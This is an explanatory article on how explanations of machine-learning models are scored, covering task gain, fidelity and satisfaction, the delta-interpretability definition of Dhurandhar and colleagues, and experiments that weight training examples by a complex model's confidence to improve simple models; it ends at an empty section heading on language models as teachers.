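# Scoring explanations by how much they improve a target model's or a person's performance

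## Three ways to score an explanation

Machine-learning models are programs that learn from examples to turn an input, such as a loan application or a medical record, into an answer. Many of them run through so many calculations that nobody can follow them, and the field of explainable AI, or interpretability, looks for ways to explain how they reach their answers. Researchers score these explanations in three ways: by how much better a person or a program does a task with the explanation than without it (gain), by how closely the explanation matches the model (fidelity), and by how much people like it (satisfaction). An explanation that scores well in one of these ways may score poorly in another.

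The explained model is the model whose behaviour an explanation is about. The receiver is the person or program that gets the explanation and whose performance counts towards the gain.

### What it means to explain a model

Explanations come in many forms, and three of them recur throughout the research on task gains.

An attribution marks which parts of an input mattered most to the output. The best-known attribution method is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The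 paper also applies LIME to a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation of one prediction included words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME's weighted sum is a kind of surrogate, but it holds only near one input. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built one meant to cover every input. The model they explained was a random forest (many decision trees that vote) trained to predict diabetes risk from patient records. They generated artificial patients, ran the forest on them, and fitted to its predictions a single decision tree with 31 nodes,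 which a person can read from top to bottom. One branch assigned low risk to certain patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who looked at the tree knew of no medical link and suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor and received advice on preventing diabetes.

The third form is a written explanation in ordinary sentences, which language models can produce for their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected two kinds for yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" One was the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering, and the other was a justification it wrote afterward. Written explanations are easy to read, but their fluency is not evidence that they match the process that produced the answer. Hong and Roth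 cite earlier experiments in which the explanation and the process did not match.

### One explanation, three scores

In an invented example, a bank has a credit model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. On 100 past applications with known outcomes, the model is right on 90. An analyst fits a small decision tree to imitate the model, and the tree gives the same answer as the model on 95 of the 100. A loan officer judging the same applications is right on 75 without the tree and 74 with it, but she rates the tree 4.5 out of 5.

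The tree's fidelity is 95%. This figure measures only how often the tree agrees with the model, and doesn't take into account the officer or what the borrowers went on to do. It doesn't determine the tree's accuracy either. There are only two possible answers, so each of the five disagreements makes either a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, and the tree could be right on anywhere from 85 to 95 applications. Fidelity and accuracy also differ in the real trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted. On a small prostate-cancer dataset, their tree matched their forest fairly well, scoring 0.900 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the forest itself scored only 0.749 against the true labels.

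Agreement between outputs is one measure of fidelity, but there are others. For an attribution, a researcher may remove the parts marked as important and check whether the model's output changes. If the parts that matter are known in advance, the researcher may instead measure how much of them the attribution covers. Researchers also call fidelity "faithfulness" or, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, "correctness".

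The officer's 4.5 is a satisfaction measure, a score taken from users' own ratings. On questionnaires of this kind, users say whether an explanation seemed clear, complete, useful or trustworthy.

The gain is the receiver's performance with the explanation minus her performance without it. Here that is 74 minus 75, a loss of one application in 100. Some formal work instead divides the error after the explanation by the error before it and calls the ratio δ. A δ below 1 is an improvement, and the officer's is 26/25, or 1.04. In a real experiment a difference of one case in 100 could easily be luck, but the figures here are meant to be exact. The officer would have been right on at least 85 applications if she had copied the tree's answer every time, so the tree held useful information that she did not turn into better decisions.

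The scores also differ in how much effort they take to collect. A computer can quickly measure agreement between a tree and a model. A rating requires a user who is willing to fill in a form. Measuring a gain requires a receiver, a task with checkable answers, and a second measurement without the explanation as a baseline.

### The true answer and the model's answer

"Performance" has so far meant getting the loan right. A researcher could instead ask the officer to predict the credit model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Her simulation accuracy is the share of the model's answers she predicts correctly, and her task accuracy is the share of loans she gets right. An explanation can raise either one without raising the other. The officer would predict the model correctly on 95 out of 100 applications by reading off the tree's answers, but her task accuracy with the same tree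 was 74 out of 100.

The two questions have different answers only when the explained model errs. On the 90 applications that the credit model gets right, one reply is correct for both questions. On the other ten, the true answer and the model's answer are opposites. A receiver who had learned to imitate the model perfectly, and gave its answers as her own, would score 100 on simulation and 90 on the loans. An infallible judge of borrowers who knew nothing about the model, and assumed it agreed with her, would score 100 on the loans and 90 on simulation.

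The infallible judge's 90% is a problem for simulation tests because it looks like understanding of the model but comes entirely from her understanding of loans. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. To deal with this problem, they balanced their test items between ones the model had got right and ones it had got wrong, so that guessing the true label would no longer give a high score. Hong and Roth instead described the language model to participants as a robot and told them to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own view of the right one.

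Few experiments have put both questions to the same people about the same cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did so with apartment prices in New York. Participants saw an apartment's features and guessed what price a model would predict. They then saw the model's prediction and estimated the actual selling price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *a* the actual price, and *u* with a subscript the participant's guess at each, the two errors are

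simulation error = |*m* − *u*ₘ|  and  prediction error = |*a* − *u*ₐ|.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its outputs, and the formula used either two features or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's outputs best. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well the four groups that had a model estimated real prices. For one apartment with an unusual layout of one bedroom and two bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the formula gave worse estimates than people who could not.

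Seeing a model's workings doesn't necessarily make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In a later experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its errors better than similar participants had in the earlier experiment. In another, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. The researchers think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they failed to notice the strange layout.

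The same split applies to correctness, since an explanation can be right about the model but wrong about the task. Baer and colleagues describe a model that has picked up a spurious pattern. An explanation that reports this pattern faithfully is correct about the model, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how to do the task. A receiver who trusts it will predict the model well and may repeat the model's mistakes.

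### An undefined word and three levels of test

Much of this vocabulary goes back to two papers that criticized the state of the field. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, others wanted clues about causes in the world or a way to check that decisions were fair, and one property would not necessarily serve all these aims.

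Lipton divided the proposals into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person could hold the whole of it in mind, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, whether the training procedure is well understood. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever else people can extract from a finished model, including written accounts, images that highlight parts of an input, and similar past cases. The distinction let him dispute the common belief that simple kinds of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. A decision tree that is deep enough, or a linear formula with enough terms, can be harder to take in than a compact network. (Lipton's "simulatability" means that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, which is a stricter demand than predicting its answers.)

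He proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also warned that tuning explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands can produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They criticized evaluation for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

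Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. Doctors make diagnoses or loan officers decide on loans using the explanation, and the researcher checks whether their work improves. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the improvement with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped, which is a demanding baseline.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so lay participants can replace scarce experts. A participant might choose the better of two explanations, or see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The second task, called forward simulation, is the usual way to measure simulation accuracy.

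Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for an explanation's quality, such as a model's sparsity. This costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated. One open problem they listed is which proxies are good for which real tasks.

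The levels describe who takes part and how realistic the task is, while the three scores describe what gets counted, so the two do not match one to one. A satisfaction rating needs a person but can come from a real application or a toy one. Agreement between a surrogate and its model is a computed proxy. A gain can be measured at any level, since the receiver may be a doctor at work, a volunteer in an online study, or another program. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, describes another scheme with four classes of measure: the goodness of the explanation, satisfaction, performance, and the user's mental model of how the system works.

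*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of computed proxies, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and condensed them to 41. Tests with people are much rarer. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is probably an undercount, because they examined only papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey of 300 conference papers had found tests with users in about one in five. But they note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. Some of the studies they found asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, yes or no.

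In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe a field that still lacks agreed standards ten years after Lipton's complaint. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. For explanations meant for users, the most direct measure they name is whether people do the task better. They call experiments with people critical because earlier studies suggest that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

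## Defining interpretability as a reduction in a target model's error

In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and two colleagues at IBM (2017) define a method of explanation as interpretable to the degree that the information it passes on reduces the receiver's error. Researchers can also measure this gain without taking a position on what interpretability is. The four presented the idea at a workshop in 2017. A longer version, *TIP* (2017), short for "Typifying the Interpretability of Procedures", was last revised in October 2018.

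Most definitions of interpretability are about people. Kim's (2024) lecture slides quote one by Miller: "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition requires neither a human nor a cause. The receiver of the explanation, which they call the target model, may be a person, a decision tree, a linear formula or something with superhuman abilities. They include simple programs because these allow cleaner tests of the definition. Anyone can state exactly how much complexity a linear formula can handle, but nobody knows how to do this for a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim had also proposed evaluations without people, but only as stand-ins for evaluations with people.

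### The definition

The target model, *M*, belongs to a hypothesis class *H*, which is the set of all models of one form that training can choose between. For a linear formula that uses five facts about a borrower, *H* contains every formula that multiplies those five facts by some weights and adds up the results. Training picks one set of weights. An explanation procedure then sends information *I* to the target model, which becomes a new model, *M*(*I*). If *e* stands for a model's expected error, the procedure is δ-interpretable when

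*e*(*M*(*I*)) ≤ δ · *e*(*M*),  with *M*(*I*) still in *H*.

With a δ of 0.8, the new error is at most 80% of the old one. The condition about *H* means that the information must be usable by the receiver. If the receiver is a linear formula, it can use advice to give income more weight, because the result is another linear formula. It can't use "Debt matters only for applicants under 30", even if that is true, because a formula that adds up facts separately can't represent the combination of debt and age, though a decision tree could.

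Because the definition says "at most", a procedure that is 0.5-interpretable is also 0.8-interpretable, and every procedure is δ-interpretable for some large enough δ, as long as the receiver made some errors to begin with. Calling a procedure "δ-interpretable" therefore means very little without the value of δ. The value worth reporting is the smallest one that holds, which is the new error divided by the old. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the resulting order of procedures to complexity classes in computer science, which sort problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The order holds only for one receiver and one population of cases, so a procedure that does well for decision trees may do nothing for linear formulas.

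The researcher also chooses the population. It can be all borrowers, or give extra weight to borrowers who resemble one refused applicant. The same definition therefore covers explanations of whole models and of single decisions.

This definition doesn't require a model to be explained. The information could come from an expert, a textbook, or what Dhurandhar and colleagues call an oracle. They also give a narrower definition for the more familiar case, in which the information comes from a complex model. A complex model is δ-interpretable relative to a target model if some procedure derives information from the complex model and, by passing it on, reduces the target model's error to at most δ times its previous value. This makes interpretability a property of the complex model rather than of the procedure. One procedure's failure doesn't show that the model is uninterpretable, because another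 might succeed. The calculation doesn't include the complex model's own error, so the target model's error may remain far higher than the complex model's or fall below it.

The paper's opening example shows the kind of transfer intended. A neural network had learned to tell malicious software from ordinary software very well. People later found that it relied mainly on how grammatical the comments in the code were, since malware writers put little effort into making their code readable. This finding fits in one sentence, and a person or a very simple program could use it.

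### Robustness to altered data

A receiver may improve on ordinary test cases and still fail on cases that differ from them slightly. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore add a second number, γ (gamma), which they calculate from a second test set of altered data. The alterations might be small changes to an image, or a lopsided mix of cases. If *r* is the error on the altered data and *e* the error on the ordinary data, a procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable when it satisfies the first inequality and also

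*r*(*M*(*I*)) − *e*(*M*(*I*)) ≤ γ · (*r*(*M*) − *e*(*M*)).

Each side contains a gap between the two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of ordinary cases and 30% of altered ones, a gap of 20 points. After it receives some information, its error rates fall to 8% and 20%, a gap of 12 points. Then δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.6.

A low γ is weak evidence on its own, because the gap also narrows when ordinary performance gets worse. If the same classifier's error rose from 10% to 25% on ordinary cases and stayed at 30% on altered ones, γ would be 0.25, which looks excellent, but δ would be 2.5. δ can also improve while γ worsens. In one worked case in *TIP*, δ is 0.931 and γ is 1.071, so the error fell by about 7% while the gap grew by about 7%.

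Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that robustness is a separate concern only because tests are incomplete. If a researcher could test a model on every case in the population, a low error would already account for the awkward cases. The algebra is consistent with this, because when the altered data come from the same population as the ordinary data and both errors are exact, each gap is zero, the second inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, and only δ remains.

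The paper's table of published studies lists γ as 0 for any study without a robustness test, because the ordinary data was also used as the altered data. A reader could easily mistake this 0 for perfect robustness, when it means that nobody tested robustness.

### The parent, the teacher and the student

*TIP* uses an analogy to defend judging explanations by performance. A teacher (the explanation procedure) gives lessons to a student (the target model), and a parent (the observer) wants to know whether the student has understood them. The parent can't look inside the student's head, but can compare the student's performance before and after the lessons. If nothing has changed, the parent has no grounds for thinking that the student understood them. The same applies to anyone who watches a person or a program receive an explanation.

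The 2017 version has a different argument, based on relevance. People who ask for an explanation expect it to be relevant to the task at hand. Dhurandhar and colleagues think that without this requirement, anything a person could spell out would count as an explanation of everything else. They test for relevance by checking whether the information improves performance.

The parent's position is a good reason to want behavioural evidence, but it doesn't determine which behaviour to measure. A student can understand a lesson that the exam doesn't cover. Someone who learns that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" is no better at sorting the posts, so δ for that task would be about 1. The new knowledge would instead improve their simulation accuracy. The definition allows researchers to use simulation accuracy as the measure of performance, as in a later score called normalised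 simulatability gain. But then the result depends heavily on the choice of task, which the definition leaves open. A student can also improve without understanding, by memorising the answer key.

Dhurandhar and colleagues define performance broadly. For programs that sort data into groups without any correct answers, they would use the standard measures of how well the groups hold together. For programs that learn by trial and error, they would use reward. For a person who doesn't plan to act on an explanation, they suggest that satisfaction could serve as the metric. Including satisfaction seems like a mistake, because it is poor evidence that the person understood the explanation. In her slides, Kim recommends evaluation with the end task in mind and dismisses "users like the explanation" as uninformative.

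### Published studies on one scale

Because δ is a ratio without units, it can be used to compare very different studies. Dhurandhar and colleagues used it to compare a range of methods. The table below shows four of their values, recalculated, and a fifth, for defensive distillation, as they reported it.

| Information passed on | Receiver | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
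| Decision set | Students | 50% (guessing) | 3% | 0.06 |
| Decision list | Students | 50% (guessing) | 18% | 0.36 |
| 19 disease variables | Linear cost formula | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Short rule list | Process engineer | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
| Defensive distillation | Neural network | not printed | not printed | 1.27 |

The two lowest values come from an experiment with 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford. Some saw a decision set, whose if-then rules each stand alone. Others saw a decision list, which links its rules with "else", so a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. The rules were about diagnosing diseases, and the students answered true-or-false questions such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of lung cancer. Students got 97% right with the decision set and 82% with the decision list. A common mistake with the list was to forget that a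 rule depends on the ones above it.

No group in that experiment answered without any rules, so the 50% is what a person would score by guessing. The questions were about the rules themselves, and a person without them could do little but guess. The 0.06 therefore reflects how easily students could read a decision set, and isn't evidence that they became better at diagnosis. The value also depends on the form of the question. When students had to describe in words the patients who have a given disease, 81% of the descriptions from the decision set were correct, against 17% from the decision list. Hardly anyone could write a correct description by chance, so the error before is close to 100%, and δ becomes about 0.19 for the set and 0.83 for the list.

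In the manufacturing case, Dhurandhar and colleagues analysed data on 8,926 wafers, the slices of silicon that carry computer chips, with thousands of measurements such as temperatures and gas flows. They showed an engineer a list of at most four rules, which he used to identify and fix a problem with some of the gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, which they consider valuable because even small increases in yield are worth a great deal of money. This is the only case in the table where a person used the information to change something in the world. However, it involved only one engineer and one before-and-after comparison. Without a second production line that carried on unchanged, it's hard to know how much of the one-point increase was due to the rules.

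The health-cost figures come from *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model* (Chang and Weiner, 2010), which used the 2002 medical records of 164,562 people in Taiwan to predict each person's health spending in 2003. Its error measure is the average difference between predicted and actual spending, as a percentage of average spending. The error can exceed 100% because a few people have very large bills that are hard to predict. A linear formula with 32 broad groups of diagnoses, plus facts such as age and sex, had an error of 103.64%. Adding 19 variables for specific diseases, selected from a list of 264, reduced the error to 95.83%. Average spending was 14,741 New Taiwan dollars a year, so the average error fell by roughly 1,150 New Taiwan dollars, or about 36 US dollars at the time.

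The δ for the same two formulas depends on the error measure, so a δ reported without its measure is incomplete. Chang and Weiner also report that the share of spending variation accounted for rose from 10.1% with one formula to 21.9% with the other. The unexplained share, which reflects squared errors, therefore fell from 89.9% to 78.1%, giving a δ of about 0.87 instead of 0.925. Neither measure is wrong, but squaring gives large errors more influence.

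Defensive distillation is the only entry in the table that increased the target model's error. It trains a network on the confidence scores of an earlier network to make the new one harder to fool with small changes to the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues used another team's results on images of handwritten digits to calculate a δ of 1.27 and a γ of 0.8, but they do not report the accuracies behind these ratios. If the network's original errors were *e* on ordinary images and *r* on altered ones, its new error on altered images is 1.27*e* + 0.8(*r* − *e*), or 0.8*r* + 0.47*e*. Distillation therefore lowers the error on altered images only if the network originally made more than 2.35 times as many errors on them as on ordinary images.

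Some of the published δ values need care. For K-medoids, a method that picks out representative examples, the text of *TIP* reports that accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.2%. That means errors of 25.9% and 20.8%, a ratio of 0.80, but the printed δ is 0.73. MMD-critic, another method of choosing examples, has a δ of 0.24 in the 2017 version and 0.92 in the 2018 version. The 0.1 that Dhurandhar and colleagues give for LIME is a score for finding the features that truly mattered, which is a form of fidelity and not a gain on a task. The table is better for showing that one scale can hold all these studies than for ranking the methods.

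### When ratios and percentage points disagree

The gain in percentage points and δ are two ways of expressing the same pair of errors:

gain = *e*(*M*) · (1 − δ).

If two explanations go to the same receiver with the same starting error, the one with the lower δ always has the larger gain. The order can reverse when the starting errors differ. An explanation that raises a receiver's accuracy from 98% to 99% halves its error, so δ is 0.5 and the gain is one percentage point. An explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% has a worse δ, 0.8, but a larger gain of ten points.

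Which order makes sense depends on the consequences of the errors. Over 1,000 decisions, going from 98% to 99% accuracy prevents 10 errors and going from 50% to 60% prevents 100, and a hospital or bank that simply wants fewer errors should care about that difference. The ratio is more informative when the remaining errors are the hard ones, since someone who is already right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points from any explanation. But the ratio is also less reliable at that level of accuracy. On a test of 100 cases, 98% and 99% differ by one answer, so a single lucky guess can halve δ.

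### Explaining or just teaching

Critics can object that δ does not distinguish an explanation from better training. Suppose an engineer gives a decision tree 10,000 more examples with correct labels, and its error falls by a fifth. The labels are information and the target model is still a decision tree, so the procedure is 0.8-interpretable, although nobody has explained anything. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, because Dhurandhar and colleagues themselves treat a training label as one bit of information, and a confidence score as richer information of the same sort, since it also conveys how likely the label is.

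The narrower definition excludes this example because the information has to come from a complex model. But it still allows the engineer to have a neural network label the 10,000 examples and train the tree on those labels, which is ordinary distillation. *TIP* discusses how its framework relates to distillation, to boosting (training a series of models that correct one another's errors and combining them) and to machine teaching (choosing the examples from which a learner will learn fastest). If the receiver is a single decision tree, boosting typically produces a weighted vote of many trees, which the rule about the hypothesis class excludes. The rule allows distillation and machine teaching here because both still produce a single tree.

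The best reply available to Dhurandhar and colleagues is that, in *TIP*, the receiver stays within a fixed class *H* that people can read. A person can inspect whatever the neural network passed on to the tree, and to that extent the transfer has made something about the network's knowledge accessible. This reply is reasonable for trees and short formulas. It doesn't work for the definition as first stated, because they wrote explicitly in 2017 that the target model need not be interpretable and is only a benchmark for the relevance of the information. It also doesn't help with defensive distillation, where the information goes from one neural network to another and no person learns anything from it.

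Others in the field have described such transfers as teaching. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (2018) uses a neural network's confidence scores to train simpler models, and one of its reviewers summarized the method as transferring knowledge from a teacher model to a student model. Philosophers tend to focus on understanding instead. Räz describes interpretability as the problem of understanding properties of machine-learning models. By that standard, improving a tree's performance on a task does not make the network interpretable unless somebody also learns something about the network.

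A defender of δ might answer that an explanation doesn't have to be an exact description. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that explanation methods resemble idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subjects but can still provide genuine understanding of them. This is a good defence of an explanation that helps a receiver without closely matching the explained model, but it doesn't help with the 10,000 labels, where nobody understands anything better than before.

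So the objection succeeds against the general definition. δ measures how much useful information a procedure conveys to a particular receiver. That is close to what people want from an explanation when the receiver is a person, or a small model that a person will read, but "interpretable" is the wrong word for what has improved when the receiver is a neural network.

### The nineteen extra variables

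The health-cost case may not meet the definition, even for readers who accept it. The receiver started as a linear formula with 32 groups of diagnoses and ended as one with 32 groups and 19 specific diseases. If *H* includes only formulas with those 32 groups, the new formula is outside it, and the 0.925 doesn't count.

Dhurandhar and colleagues allow for such additions, writing that information for a linear model can concern how to change its weights or which features to consider. The most natural way to make this consistent is to let *H* contain the linear formulas over all the available variables. The original formula is then the member of *H* that gives the specific diseases a weight of zero, and adding 19 diseases only changes some weights.

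But the complex model is also a linear formula, so the rule that was supposed to keep the receiver simple would allow the receiver to become the complex model. Chang and Weiner fitted all their models by ordinary linear regression, and the one with all 264 disease variables has an error of 96.52%. In the wider class, a procedure that handed over all 264 variables would qualify, with a δ of 0.93, nearly the same as for the 19 that Chang and Weiner selected.

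A limit on the number of variables would solve this. A maximum of 60 diagnosis variables, for example, would allow the formula with 51 and exclude the one with 264. But a researcher would have to fix the limit before seeing the results, and δ provides no basis for choosing it. Dhurandhar and colleagues mention one possible basis, the finding that people hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. They suggest studying target models that use no more than seven, which would exclude even the formula with 51 diagnosis variables.

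## Improving a simple model with information from a complex one

The IBM researchers who defined δ also built a procedure to lower it. *TIP* describes how to pass information from an accurate complex model (the explained model) to a simple one (the receiver). The information is a single number for each training example, which sets how much that example counts when the simple model is retrained.

### Weighting examples by confidence

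A classifier usually gives a probability to each possible label. Its confidence in an example is the probability it gives to the correct label. If a network gives 0.95 to "cat" for a photo of a cat, the photo is probably typical. If it gives 0.19, the photo may be ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled. Confidence weighting takes four steps:

1. Train the complex model on one part of the labelled data.
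2. Run it on the rest and record its confidence in each correct label.
3. Use these confidences as weights on the examples.
4. Train the simple model on the weighted examples.

The split matters because large networks are close to certain about nearly every example they trained on, which would make the weights almost equal.

Ordinary training looks for the settings with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *w*ᵢ its weight and *m* the number of examples, confidence weighting instead minimises

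(1/*m*) · Σ *w*ᵢ ℓᵢ.

A mistake on the typical cat photo then adds five times as much to the training loss as the same mistake on the odd one. A simple model can't fit every example, and the weights keep the examples it can't fit from making it worse on those it could get right.

*TIP* justifies this mathematically, assuming that the complex model's probabilities are correct. Suppose there are two labels and the complex model gives one of them 90%. A simple model will be wrong on 10% of such cases if it picks that label and on 90% if it picks the other, so disagreeing with the complex model raises its error rate by 80 percentage points. If the complex model gives the more probable label only 55%, disagreeing raises the error rate by 10 points. One version of the method therefore weights each example by how far the more probable label's probability is from one half.

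For simple models that output probabilities, *TIP* derives an upper bound on the square of the simple model's error. The bound is the sum of the simple model's loss, weighted by the complex model's probabilities, and a penalty that shrinks as the simple model's own probabilities move away from 50%. Training that reduces this sum lowers the bound but doesn't guarantee improvement, because the actual error can rise and still stay below the bound.

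The bound is also, if anything, a better argument for distillation, the main alternative to confidence weighting. Distillation trains the simple model to reproduce the complex model's probabilities for every label. The weighted loss in the bound covers every label too, and without the penalty it is the loss that basic distillation minimises. Confidence weighting keeps only the part of that loss for the correct label.

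### The 2018 experiments

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The complex model was an 18-unit neural network trained on 30,000 images. The simple models were cut-down versions of it, trained on another 20,000 images. The smallest had three of the network's main building blocks and was about a fifth of its size.

A second test involved predicting whether people would find a molecule's smell pleasant. The data covered hundreds of molecules, each with thousands of chemical features and a rating averaged over almost 50 people. The simple model was a lasso, a linear formula that gives most features a weight of zero. Its error fell from 0.32 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 of the complex model, a random forest.

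The third test came from a chip factory. The models had to use 5,104 measurements to predict whether the amount of metal etched from a wafer would be too low, within specification or too high. An engineer there preferred decision trees, although a neural network was far more accurate.

| Task and simple model | Complex model | Before | After weighting | δ | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
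| CIFAR-10, smallest network | 84.5% | 73.15% | 76.27% | 0.88 | 65.84% |
| CIFAR-10, largest small network | 84.5% | 79.90% | 82.09% | 0.89 | 77.30% |
| Smell, lasso | 76% | 68% | 74% | 0.81 | not reported |
| Factory, decision tree | 91.2% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 0.89 | 75.6% |
| Home loans, decision tree | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 0.98 | not reported |

All the simple models improved, but the CIFAR-10 gain could be due to extra data. The complex model had trained on 30,000 images that the small networks never saw, so the weights carried some information from those images. A small network trained on all 50,000 images would have shown how much this mattered, but the results don't include one. Someone who has the extra images would need to know whether using the weights works better than simply training on those images.

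### Was distillation given a fair chance?

On CIFAR-10, every small network did worse with distillation than with plain training. The smallest lost more than seven points, which gives a δ of 1.27. *TIP* suggests that distillation works best when the smaller network is as deep as the original and only has thinner layers. That may partly explain the losses, but the set-up also put distillation at a disadvantage.

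The distilled networks trained only on the complex model's probabilities. The complex model was wrong on 15.5% of the 20,000 training images, so the distilled networks learned to favour a wrong answer on roughly 3,100 of them. Plain training and confidence weighting both used the true label for every image. Distillation often uses both the probabilities and the true labels, which would have removed much of this disadvantage.

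The choice of temperature is also odd. Distillation divides the complex model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, which shows more about the labels ranked second and third, while one below 1 exaggerates the leading label. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 50 and chose 0.5, using a validation set of only 500 images. They didn't try 1, the value that matches their own bound. For the largest of the small networks, test accuracy was 77.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 68.0% at 10.5 and 75.1% at 40.5. This erratic pattern suggests that training was unstable. The other training settings were carried over unchanged from the plain networks.

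These experiments are decent evidence that confidence weighting beats plain training, but poor evidence that it beats distillation. The factory comparison is closer (77.1% for confidence weighting against 75.6% for distillation) and more believable, because distillation did improve on the original tree there.

### When the best model is too confident

*TIP* also tested whether a better complex model produces a better simple one. Using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it took weights from five networks with between 25,000 and 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and applied them to a network with about 8,000. The larger the complex network, the more accurate it was. All five improved the simple network, but the second smallest, with about 50,000 parameters, helped most. Its δ was 0.95, against 0.98 for the largest.

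This happened because the largest network had a confidence of about 1 for almost 98% of the examples. Giving nearly every example a weight close to 1 is practically the same as using no weights, so the small network being trained received almost no information. The smaller network used as a source of weights was less confident, and its confidences separated easy digits from hard ones better. The largest network may well have contained more information about which digits were hard, but its final confidences didn't convey it.

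ProfWeight, the method in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, gets this information from the network's intermediate layers. The researchers attached a probe to several of these layers. Each probe is a linear classifier that predicts the label from what its layer has computed, while the network itself stays fixed. Even early probes are confident about a neatly written 4, but confidence about a messy one may rise only near the last layer, although the network's final output is equally certain for both. ProfWeight averages the confidences across the layers, leaving out probes that are less accurate than the simple model, and uses the average as the example's weight.

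On CIFAR-10 this made little difference. The smallest network reached 76.56% accuracy, compared with 76.27% using the final confidences alone, and one of the four networks did slightly worse with the average. The complex model was wrong often enough on CIFAR-10 that its final confidences already varied. In the factory, where the network was right on 91.2% of wafers, the decision tree's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 87.3%, compared with 77.1% using the final confidences alone. The δ of 0.49 is by far the largest improvement in this line of work. The tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues reached 77.5% on the same data.

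Neither method accounts for what the simple model can already do. *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2019, revised 2020) weights each example by the complex model's confidence in the correct label divided by the simple model's, so the weights depend on the receiver, as δ does. Suppose the complex model's confidence is 0.9. If the simple model's is 0.3, the weight is 3. If it is also 0.9, the weight is 1, because the simple model has little left to learn from that example. If it is 0.05, the ratio is 18, which probably means that the example is too hard for the simple model. The method therefore sets the weight to zero when the ratio exceeds a chosen cutoff, which happened for fewer than 1% of examples.

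The tests covered six small public datasets, two kinds of complex model and two kinds of simple model, for 24 combinations. The ratio lowered the simple model's error in 21 combinations and left it unchanged in three. Plain confidence weighting did much worse than expected from the 2018 results. It lowered the error in 13 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and raised it in four. In one case, the ratio brought a single decision tree's error to 4.06%, the same as that of the 100 combined trees that supplied the confidences. Many of the other gains were under one percentage point, and some of the datasets had only a few hundred records.

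### Language models as teachers

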